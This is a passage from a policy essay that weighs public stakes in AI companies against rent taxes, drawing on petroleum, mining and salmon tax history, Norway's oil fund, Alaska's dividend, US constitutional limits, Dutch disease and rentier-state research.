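Governments have also taken less when they needed investors. Osmundsen and Løvås show in *Trends and trade-offs in petroleum tax design* that governments' share of oil profits generally rose with prices from 1974 to 1984, fell until 2003 and then rose again. They count Norway and Angola among the few countries whose systems remained stable as prices rose.

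Many governments have signed contracts promising not to change a company's taxes. But Daniel and Sunley, in Daniel and colleagues' book, report that more than 30 countries had revised their petroleum contracts or taxes since 1999, including some that had made such promises. They think the promises can still delay a change, because the company might sue.

### Britain's temporary levy

The United States has stronger checks on its government than most countries that nationalised oil, so a sudden seizure of AI companies is less likely. But strong institutions don't prevent frequent tax changes. Britain introduced its Energy Profits Levy in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. Oil and gas producers pay it on top of existing taxes of 40 percent on their profits.

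| Announced | Levy | Combined rate | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | December 2025 |
| November 2022 | 35% | 75% | March 2028 |
| March 2024 | 35% | 75% | March 2029 |
| October 2024 | 38% | 78% | March 2030 |

A Conservative government made the first three announcements and a Labour government made the last. Energy Connects' *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in ‘Bitter Blow’ to Sector* reports that prices had fallen by then but the government wanted the revenue. In November 2025 Labour again refused to end the levy early, dismissing complaints that it hurt investment and jobs (Tanas and Mazneva, 2025, *Windfall tax stays*). OEUK, the industry's trade body, predicted in *Government Budget delivers bitter blow to UK’s energy workers and industry* (2025) that the decision would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. That is a lobby group's estimate, and production from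 Britain's ageing fields was already declining.

Britain's combined rate is now the same as Norway's, but investors also care about when the rate changes. Suppose a company with plenty of other profits spends £100 on a project that later brings in £150. It can deduct the £100 at once, and there is no interest.

| Tax rate when the company spends | Tax rate when it earns | Company's gain after tax |
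|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | £30 |
| 78% | 78% | £11 |
| 40% | 78% | –£27 |
| 78% | 40% | £68 |

The company makes money under a steady 78 percent tax but loses £27 if the rate rises from 40 to 78 percent after it invests. The last row shows the opposite problem, where a company that spends just before the levy ends can deduct its costs at the high rate and pay the low rate on its income. It gains more than the £50 the project earns before tax, so it might invest in a project that loses money before tax.

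The UK government has tried to make future changes more predictable. Its *Oil and Gas* (2026) explains a draft law of July 2026 that would introduce a permanent levy once the present one ends. The levy would take 35 percent of revenue above a threshold price, which for 2026–27 is $90 a barrel for oil and will rise with inflation. If oil sold for $110, a company would pay $7 a barrel. The new levy ignores costs, so it is not a rent tax, but companies would know in advance how much more they would owe when prices rise. Osmundsen thinks a government can adopt such a tax without losing credibility, as long as it is part of the original terms.

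The present levy could end before 2030 if oil and gas prices both fell far enough. That looked unlikely in late 2026, because fossil-fuel prices had risen 83 percent in the year to September, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026). Ministers have promised that the levy will end in 2030 at the latest. AGCC's *Government publishes full details of post EPL North Sea tax regime* quotes that promise from Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, but by October John Healey held the post.

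### Australia gives up its mining tax

Australia had the opposite experience. In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed a 40 percent resource super profits tax, to start in 2012. It would have applied to mining profits above the government bond rate, and the state would have guaranteed companies a 40 percent credit for their losses. Economists could defend the low threshold because of this guarantee, but to many voters it sounded as if the government considered any return above about 6 percent a super profit. Mining companies placed little value on the guarantee and spent about A$22 million campaigning against the tax.

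Labor replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard less than eight weeks after he announced the tax, though he had other political problems. Gillard negotiated a weaker tax with the three largest mining companies, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata.

| Feature | Tax proposed in May 2010 | Tax that began in July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Most minerals | Iron ore and coal |
| Effective rate | 40% | 22.5% |
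| Interest on unused losses | Government bond rate | Bond rate plus 7 percentage points |
| Credit for losses that remain at the end | Guaranteed | None |
| Expected revenue in the first two years | A$12 billion | A$10.5 billion |

The new tax raised only about A$200 million in its first year. Commodity prices had fallen, and companies could deduct the market value of mines they already owned. They could also credit the royalties they paid to state governments against the tax, so when the states raised royalties, the federal government lost revenue.

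Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the 2013 election after promising to abolish the tax, and parliament repealed it in September 2014. Labor had used the expected revenue to justify new benefits, including payments to families with schoolchildren. To get the repeal through the Senate, the government agreed to keep several of those benefits until after the next election. Political support for the benefits was therefore strong enough to delay their removal, but not to save the tax.

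An American rent tax could fail in the same way if it raised almost nothing for years while AI companies deducted their past losses. Companies would have a strong reason to fight the tax, and voters would have received little from it.

### Norway taxes its salmon farms

Norway's salmon tax shows that a country can impose a rent tax on an established industry. Salmon farmers need licences to use sheltered coastal waters, and the limited supply of licences helps them earn economic rent. In 2019 an official committee recommended a 40 percent rent tax. The government at the time rejected it and chose a small fee on each kilogram of fish.

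A new government revived the idea in September 2022, again at 40 percent. Shares in the largest producers fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent in a day. Companies suspended investments, and some announced temporary layoffs at processing plants. They objected particularly to the government's plan to calculate the tax from official prices, because many had already agreed to sell their fish for less.

The government cut the proposed rate to 35 percent in March 2023, and parliament passed the tax at 25 percent in May, backdated to January. With the ordinary company tax of 22 percent, the combined rate is 47 percent. Labour, which introduced the tax, stayed in power after the 2025 election, so no government that opposed the tax from the start has yet taken office.

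The fall in share prices doesn't show that the tax would stop worthwhile new investment, since companies can deduct new equipment at once. Much of the loss fell on people who had bought shares or licences at prices that already included the expected rent, so for them the tax worked like a one-time levy on wealth. Norway's long record of stability with oil companies didn't prevent this, perhaps because it had never promised salmon farmers the same.

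### Selling shares and repealing taxes

A parliament can repeal a tax in one year and restore it a few years later at the same rate. Shares are harder to recover once sold. If a government sells 5 percent of a company for $50 billion and the company then triples in value, the next government needs $150 billion to buy the stake back.

But a government that sells shares at least gets paid for them, whereas Australia got nothing from mining companies in return for abolishing its tax. A state that sells at a fair price and saves the money is no poorer, although it gives up its claim on any later windfall. However, ministers who want to cut taxes or borrowing before an election may be tempted to spend the proceeds. After Britain sold its oil holdings in the 1980s, its governments could claim oil profits only through taxes.

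Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this administration or the next could unwind a contract-based stake without consulting the public. They expect a stake created by law to last longer. Repealing a law requires votes in Congress, while officials and a company can renegotiate a contract in private. But a contract can give investors more protection from the government. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after a new law broke its contracts with savings banks.

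A large stake also makes the state less tempted to raise taxes later, because higher taxes, like fines, lower the value of its own shares. However, a government that needs cash may not worry much about a lower share price.

### Alaska's dividend

People who receive money from a public fund every year have a reason to defend it. The best evidence comes from Alaska, where voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 through a constitutional amendment that prevents politicians from spending the principal. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but under an ordinary law rather than the constitution.

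In 1999, after oil prices had fallen, Alaska's officials asked voters whether the state could spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on public services. About 83 percent said no, and politicians dropped the plan. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which reduced each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger dividends.

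Even so, the legislature has not resumed paying the full dividend under the old formula. Since 2018 it has used a large part of the fund's earnings to pay for state government. Recipients made cutting the dividend politically risky but could not prevent it. The constitution has protected the principal, so it is hard to tell how well voters would have defended it on their own.

The size of the payment probably affects whether the policy survives a change of government. The Sanders bill might provide roughly $1,000 a year, similar to Alaska's recent dividends, but few people would fight to keep the $7 from a donation by OpenAI alone.

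Congress could protect the public's claim more strongly by giving shares directly to citizens. The shares would then be private property, and a later government would have to compensate citizens for taking them. But many would sell their shares, perhaps before the windfall arrived, unless Congress prohibited sales.

### Why investors may expect a second levy

Senator Sanders describes his levy on AI shares as a one-time tax, but he can't bind a later Congress. His reasons for the first levy would support a second. Companies will keep training models on what the public writes, and if AI succeeds, their private shareholders will become much richer again. A successful first levy would also show that Congress can collect such a tax.

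If investors see a 20 percent chance that Congress will soon take half of their remaining shares, they will pay about 10 percent less for those shares now. The market value of a $7 trillion public fund would fall to $6.3 trillion, and companies would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money.

New companies would still face the levy. A start-up would owe half of its stock when its AI sales passed the bill's $200 million threshold. If it was worth $4 billion then, its owners would lose $2 billion. They would have a reason to keep sales just below the threshold unless further growth would more than double the company's value.

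They could also sell the company to an established developer first. If OpenAI paid $4 billion in cash for the start-up, its owners would keep the full price. A levy meant to reduce the concentration of wealth could therefore push promising competitors to sell to the largest companies. Congress could reduce this effect by taking half of only the value above a threshold such as $10 billion. A company worth $12 billion would then give up $1 billion of stock, or about 8 percent. Founders would still expect to lose part of the value of a very successful company, but they would have no reason to keep sales below a particular level.

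Congress could also offer a contract that rules out another levy for a number of years. Chile once let foreign mining companies choose a guaranteed tax rate of 42 percent instead of the ordinary 35 percent, according to Daniel and Sunley. Companies usually took the guarantee while their mines were losing money and the higher rate cost them nothing, then gave it up once they made profits. An American version would need to prevent companies from dropping the guarantee as soon as it became expensive.

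AI's short investment cycle should discourage Congress from breaking a promise by imposing a second levy, because investors could respond quickly. This protection would weaken if one developer became profitable enough to pay for its own expansion. The government would then need new investors less, as it does once the last oil platform has been built.

Altman's proposal has the same weakness for the companies. If OpenAI gave the state 5 percent of its shares to avoid a larger levy, a later Congress could still impose one.

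### What the US Constitution allows

The Constitution might block a levy on shares. One objection is that the levy would be a direct tax, like a tax on land, which Congress must divide among the states in proportion to their population. Suppose two states have equal populations, but one has $900 billion of AI shares and the other has $100 billion. To raise $500 billion, Congress would have to collect $250 billion from each. The rate would be about 28 percent in the first state and an impossible 250 percent in the second.

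The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, so a tax on AI profits faces little risk. A levy on shares doesn't depend on income, so Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe theirs as an excise, a tax on an activity, which Congress doesn't have to divide by population. A useful precedent is the tax on the value of corporations' capital stock that the federal government levied at various times between 1916 and 1945. In 1925 the Supreme Court treated it as an excise on doing business.

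But the rate was then only about 0.1 percent a year. Opponents could argue that taking half of a company's stock is really a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* in 2024, the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies. It deliberately left open whether Congress could tax people's holdings without dividing the tax among the states by population. Four of the nine justices expressed doubts about taxing gains that owners have not yet received.

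Somin raises the other main objection, that the levy would take private property without compensation. Courts don't normally treat a tax as a taking, because then any tax could require compensation. But in the oyster-shell case that Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite, Maryland asked for only a tenth of the shells, or their value in money, and the state controlled the oysters in its waters.

The Supreme Court stressed that last point in 2015, when it ruled that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without paying for it. The court distinguished raisins, which farmers had grown themselves, from oysters, which belonged to the public. AI companies would compare their models to the raisins. Supporters of the levy could reply that the companies built the models from the public's writing, but a court might decide that this allows individual authors to sue for copyright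 infringement without giving the state a claim on the company.

No court has ruled on a levy like the one Sanders proposes, because Congress has never passed one. The 2015 case makes his bill riskier than its supporters suggest. Letting companies pay in either cash or shares would make the levy look more like an ordinary tax. If a court decided that the government had taken property, the government would usually have to pay its fair value. The Treasury could then owe up to $7 trillion, the value of the shares that the sponsors expect the fund to receive for nothing.

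## How spending the money affects the rest of the economy and the state

A government that spends its share of AI profits at home can push up wages and prices and hurt industries that compete with foreign companies. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the Netherlands, where traditional industries became less competitive and shrank once the country began producing natural gas in the 1960s. Some also worry that governments living on oil money neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need.

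### How a boom squeezes other industries

*Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) divides an economy into energy, manufacturing and services. Energy and manufactured goods sell at world prices, which a small country can't influence. People have to buy services such as haircuts locally, so their prices depend on local supply and demand. In the simplest version of the model, workers can move between all three sectors, but equipment can't.

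When energy becomes more profitable, energy companies offer higher pay and attract workers from manufacturing and services. This is the resource movement effect. People who gain from the boom also spend more. Extra demand for goods such as cars can be met by imports at the world price, but services such as haircuts have to be supplied locally, so their prices rise and service companies compete for workers too. This is the spending effect. Manufacturers have to match the higher wages but can't raise their prices, so they shrink. Economists call the rise in service prices relative to the prices of traded goods a real appreciation. It can happen through a stronger currency or domestic inflation.

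Suppose a country has 100 workers, each paid $50,000. For every $1,000 that wages rise, manufacturers as a group employ two fewer workers, service companies two fewer, and energy companies one fewer. A boom then makes energy companies want ten more workers in total at any given wage.

| Stage | Wage | Energy workers | Manufacturing workers | Service workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $50,000 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
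| Energy companies hire, service prices unchanged | $52,000 | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| People spend the extra income | $54,000 | 16 | 32 | 52 |

In the last row, service companies can charge about 10 percent more, so they would hire ten more workers at any given wage. Manufacturing has lost eight workers, four at each stage. Wages now buy 8 percent more traded goods but about 2 percent fewer services. A worker who spends half their pay on services is roughly 3 percent better off, while one who spends nearly all of it on services is slightly worse off.

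The country as a whole is richer, so a smaller manufacturing sector is not in itself a loss, but it can become one if manufacturers were developing skills that would have raised productivity later, or if the boom ends and the factories can't easily reopen. Corden and Neary show that manufacturing can even grow if both workers and equipment can move between sectors, depending on which sectors use the most equipment per worker.

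They assume that whoever earns the extra income spends it. But they point out that governments usually take much of it in tax, so the size of the spending effect depends heavily on how governments use the revenue. In the example, a government that taxed away the extra income and invested it abroad would keep manufacturing closer to 36 workers than to 32. It could do little to keep the first four workers in manufacturing, because they left for jobs in energy.

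### Evidence from Norway, Australia and American counties

Bjørnland and Thorsrud (2014), in *Boom or gloom?*, tested the theory on data from Norway (1996–2012) and Australia (1991–2012). Using about 50 economic series for each country, they separated the effects of greater activity in the resource industry, higher commodity prices, world demand and the rest of the domestic economy. The table shows the share of variation outside the resource industry that two of these causes explain after two years.

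| Variation explained | Norway | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Output, by resource activity | 30% | 12% |
| Productivity, by resource activity | 50% | 6% |
| Employment, by commodity prices | 7% | 42% |
| Exchange rate, by commodity prices | 63% | 11% |

When the resource industry became more active, output and productivity rose in the rest of both economies. In Norway, construction and business services grew fastest, but manufacturing grew too. Bjørnland and Thorsrud think this happened because drilling in deep water requires difficult engineering, and other companies learned from it. Earlier theorists had assumed that only industries facing foreign competition learn by doing, which implied that any boom that shrank those industries would slow growth.

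Higher commodity prices helped much less when they did not come from stronger world demand. Norway's currency strengthened, and its output and employment rose only slightly. In Australia, output and employment fell, and manufacturing declined as the theory of Dutch disease predicts.

Norway's public sector hardly responded to greater oil activity but expanded when oil prices rose. So part of Norwegians' gains from high prices came from public spending. Bjørnland and Thorsrud suspect this spending also made the country's companies less competitive. Their results depend on assumptions about timing, for example that the domestic economy can't affect oil production within the same quarter. The percentages also measure how much of the ups and downs each factor explains, not how large the gains were.

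American counties all use the dollar, so comparing them can show the effects of a boom apart from its effect on the exchange rate. In their 2018 paper *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, the economists Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston used census records of individual factories to compare counties with different amounts of oil and gas underground as the national industry grew and shrank. Wages rose in oil and gas counties during booms, but manufacturing grew too, because many factories supplied the drillers or sold to local customers. Factories that sold mainly to the rest of the country shrank, but their productivity did not fall, so the paper found no sign that they had lost valuable learning. From 1969 to 2014, real wages were on average about 1 percent higher in a county whose oil and gas endowment was one standard deviation larger.

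These results are reassuring about the boom itself. They are weaker evidence about the effects of public spending, because much of the tax on a county's oil goes to state and federal governments that spend it elsewhere. The Norwegian and Australian evidence suggests that a treasury with a windfall should be more careful about public spending than about the boom.

### Norway's answer

Norway puts all the state's petroleum revenue, from both taxes and direct ownership, into a fund that invests only abroad. Each year the government takes money out to cover the gap between its spending and its other income. Under a rule introduced in 2001, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017. It can spend more in a recession and less when the economy is overheating.

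Suppose a country receives $100 billion a year from oil, saves all of it, and spends only the 3 percent annual return on its savings. It spends $3 billion in the second year and $30 billion in the eleventh, and its annual spending takes more than 33 years to reach $100 billion. The rule therefore gives other industries decades to adjust to the spending effect. It also lets the spending continue after the oil runs out.

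Norway now spends almost as much oil money as it takes in, though it reached that level slowly. Its oil fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion, or well over $2 trillion, on September 30, 2026, according to the public broadcaster NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). In October the government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion of oil money in 2027, which Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) gives as 2.7 percent of the fund. The parties that negotiated the budget in November added NOK 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The state expected to receive NOK 685.6 billion from petroleum in 2026.

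The fund also protects the budget from sudden losses. Its value fell by NOK 670 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as a year's petroleum revenue. If the state spends 3 percent of the fund's value each year, a permanent loss of that size would reduce yearly spending by about NOK 20 billion.

It is harder to show that the fund saved Norwegian manufacturing. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) reports that manufacturing fell from 20 percent of the economy in the early 1970s to 12 or 13 percent in the early 1990s, and then stabilised. The fund received its first money in 1996, roughly when the decline stopped. But manufacturing declined in all rich countries as production moved to Asia, and several of Norway's surviving manufacturers supply the oil industry.

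Mehlum and colleagues emphasise a different factor that softened the impact. As the oil money arrived, the share of women in the labour force rose from less than 40 percent to nearly 80 percent, helped by public child care and cheap higher education. Schools and hospitals could therefore hire many more people without taking them from factories. In the numerical example, this would add workers to the original 100 and hold wages down.

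### Whether the fund has made Norway complacent

*The Country that Became Too Rich*, by the economist Martin Bech Holte, was Norway's best-selling non-fiction book in 2025. He argues that Norway's oil fund has made politicians careless with money. The Economist took up his argument in 2026 in *Can a country get too rich?* The fund paid for less than 5 percent of government spending in 2008 and a fifth in 2025. Renovating the parliament building took four years instead of one and cost six times as much as expected. Medical services cost 30 percent more than in the European Union on average, and nearly one in ten Norwegians in their twenties is unemployed, about twice the Danish rate.

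Countries without an oil fund also overspend on public buildings, so the comparison with Denmark is more useful. Denmark has a similar welfare state and spends about as much per person on health care, yet it has cut waiting times for routine operations twice as fast. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and The Economist doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from the fund.

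According to the newspaper editor Skard (2026), in *Vi er feite, og slankekuren starter snart*, Norway's finance ministry warned with the 2027 budget that the government would have to find NOK 8 billion in savings from 2028 to 2030. It would need these savings even if it kept increasing its use of oil money in line with the fiscal rule. Every budget since the rule began had left politicians with extra money for new promises.

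The rule has stopped governments from emptying the fund, but it can't make them spend well. An American government that received several hundred billion dollars a year from AI companies, whether in dividends or taxes, would face the same temptation.

### Selling the shares or keeping them

A government that taxes AI companies in cash can immediately invest the money in other industries and countries. One that receives AI shares has nothing to spend or reinvest until the companies pay dividends or it sells the shares. Taking shares at least delays Dutch disease, because unsold shares don't push up the price of local services such as haircuts unless the government borrows against them.

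Keeping the shares is risky for a country whose economy already depends on AI. Suppose a state has $1 trillion invested, pays out 3 percent a year and also collects $50 billion a year in taxes from AI companies. If AI shares and tax payments then fall by 60 percent, a fund invested only in AI shares loses 60 percent of its value. A diversified fund with a quarter of its money in AI loses 15 percent if its other investments hold their value.

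| | Before the fall | After, with only AI shares | After, with a diversified fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of holding | $1 trillion | $400 billion | $850 billion |
| Yearly payout | $30 billion | $12 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Taxes from AI companies | $50 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Total yearly income | $80 billion | $32 billion | $45.5 billion |

The payout in the middle column is also optimistic. If the companies paid no dividends, a state with only AI shares would have to sell some of them at the low price to fund the payout.

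However, with a tax, the government can diversify only the money it has already collected, and next year's revenue still depends on the AI industry. Shares can therefore protect the budget better than a tax, but only if the government is willing to sell them, and the Sanders bill discourages selling.

How quickly a government should sell its AI shares depends on where the rest of its revenue comes from. The United States still gets most of its federal revenue from labour, so AI shares could serve as the insurance against falling wages that Korinek and Lockwood want. As more of its revenue came from AI profits, the shares would add to the risk to its revenue instead of offsetting it, and the case for selling them would grow.

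Diversifying is also harder for the United States than for Norway. Norway can invest its savings in a world economy many times the size of its own. American companies make up more than half the value of the world's stock markets, so a fund of several trillion dollars that avoided them would have far less to buy. Investing in ordinary shares would also leave the fund exposed to AI. Norway's fund had 72.1 percent of its money in shares in mid-2026, according to *The investments*, a report by its manager, NBIM, and one of its larger holdings is Nvidia.

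### What changes when a country exports AI

Of the effects seen with oil, the spending effect applies most directly to AI. If foreign customers pay American developers $100 billion more than the service costs to provide, and the owners or the government spend that money at home, prices should rise for housing, child care and restaurant meals. When an American law firm pays an American developer, the country gains no new foreign income to spend. Profits that go to foreign shareholders reduce the effect further.

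For now, the amounts are small compared with the American economy. Even the payout that the Sanders bill's sponsors expect is about 1 percent of it, while oil and gas supplied around 20 percent of Norway's output in the period that Bjørnland and Thorsrud studied. A small country that hosted a leading developer would be in much more danger.

AI developers employ few people, so they draw few workers away from other industries directly. But data centres compete with factories for electricians, builders and power. Corden and Neary describe North Sea oil in Britain as a boom that used few local resources and affected the economy mainly through spending. AI would probably follow that pattern once companies had built most of their data centres.

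The original model fits AI worst in assuming that wages adjust until everyone has a job. Corden and Neary note that if many people are already unemployed, a booming industry can hire them without taking workers from other employers. If AI itself put many people out of work, a government could employ some of them as teachers and carers without pushing up wages much. Copying Norway and saving nearly all the money abroad would then be a mistake, because it would withhold spending when spending would do the least harm and the most good.

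AI also makes other industries more productive. A rise in energy prices hurts companies that use energy as though their technology had become worse, and cheaper AI has the opposite effect. An American carmaker could therefore gain from AI even as the boom raised the wages it has to pay. But its Japanese competitors can buy the same models, so AI would not necessarily help the American company keep its customers.

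The effects may also depend on what causes the AI boom. In Norway, greater oil activity helped the rest of the economy because knowledge spread to other companies, whereas a higher oil price mostly brought in money and strengthened the currency. Better AI models resemble greater oil activity, while a developer raising its prices because it no longer has competitors resembles a higher oil price. Profit from such price increases is mostly economic rent, so the income that a rent tax is best at collecting could also be the most likely to cause Dutch disease, unless the government saves it.

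### Whether states that live on rents neglect their citizens

A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate its people and keep them employed. It may also have to give taxpayers a say in how it spends their money. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its income from a resource a rentier state, and many expect such a state to do less to educate and employ its people and to give them less say in spending.

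The political scientist Michael Ross tested part of this idea in a 2001 article, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* He compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and several other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous benefits may make people less inclined to demand a say in government, oil money can pay for police and soldiers, and a country can grow rich on oil without the changes in education and work that usually encourage democracy.

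Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can't show that oil causes dictatorship. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it exported any oil. Haber and Menaldo instead used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether each country became less democratic over time as its resource income grew. They generally found no such decline, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

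Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that treating this long period as a whole hides a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and from around 1980 oil did seem to help dictators stay in power. If they are right, the danger comes from the state capturing the rent, which is the purpose of both public stakes and rent taxes.

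Dictatorships with resource income also do not always neglect their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and long-serving autocrats. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's ruler had good reason to fear one.

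Mehlum and colleagues point out that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Voters could therefore use elections to influence how the government spent the money. Most voters earn less than the average income, so they gained more from public services than from tax cuts, which favour the rich. They got better health care and kept high petrol prices, while less democratic oil exporters often have poorer health care and cheap petrol. Across countries, Mehlum and colleagues find that natural resources increase growth where institutions are good and reduce it where they are bad.

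### Who owns the oil

Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal argue in *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010) that the form of ownership does more damage than the oil. They studied Russia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which all inherited petroleum from the Soviet Union but organised the industry differently. Where the state owned and controlled the industry, as in Turkmenistan, rulers could take money from the company without setting clear taxes or explaining what they spent. Where private domestic owners held it, they wanted predictable taxes and the government wanted reliable revenue. In Russia, this led the two sides to agree on a simpler tax system in the early 2000s.

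The thesis suggests that the United States should keep its AI companies in private hands and tax them under published rules. But Russia shows that this arrangement can be fragile. Within a few years, the Russian government had broken up Yukos, one of the largest private oil companies, and state-owned companies had taken over most of Yukos's assets. Norway is a difficult case for the thesis, because its state owns a great deal of oil and its institutions are excellent. However, they were already excellent beforehand, which may be why public ownership did so little harm.

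Evidence from the 1970s can't show whether ownership or income matters more, because nationalisation gave governments both control of the companies and far more money. Ross's results are consistent with either explanation. If control is the problem, a rent tax on AI companies or a small non-voting stake in them is much safer than the Sanders bill. But if the problem is dependence on the money, an 80 percent rent tax could be worse than a 5 percent stake.

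### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have extended the rentier argument to AI and call the result the "intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people produce something in return. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, schools, roads and wages would no longer pay for themselves, and those in power would put the money into more AI. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil companies still need workers, oil eventually runs out, and even dictators have to fear a revolt. AI need not run out, and it could do the work of soldiers and police.

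One proposed way to detect a resource curse is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries. Under this proposal, a rise towards the roughly 30 percent that Norway gets from oil would be a sign that the curse had begun.

The research on oil doesn't support such a firm prediction. Haber and Menaldo's results cast doubt on the average effect, and Oman and Norway show that governments can spend heavily on people whose taxes they don't need. Even without oil money, democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, and politicians rarely dare to cut these payments because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but they think few countries could do the same.

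The argument that AI profits could let a government ignore its people is strongest where AI differs from oil. Oman's ruler had to keep his people content because they could rebel, but a ruler with automated police might not have to. No oil state has had automated police, so the history of oil states can't rule out this danger. However, if competition keeps AI cheap, the profits may never become concentrated enough to support such a government.

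Choosing between a stake and a tax does little to reduce this danger, because either way the government gets its money from AI companies instead of workers. Who receives the money next matters more. In 2003, the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed that Nigeria pay its oil revenue directly to citizens, so that the government would have to tax some of it back. Suppose the stake or tax raises $1 trillion a year and public services cost $600 billion. If the government keeps the money, it can fund the services without asking anyone. If the money goes to citizens first, the government has to persuade them to pay 60 percent of it in tax.

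The same payments could come from a rent tax or from shares that citizens own themselves. Citizens' shares have stronger legal protection, but a government that no longer needed the cooperation of its soldiers and officials could ignore the courts and stop either kind of payment.
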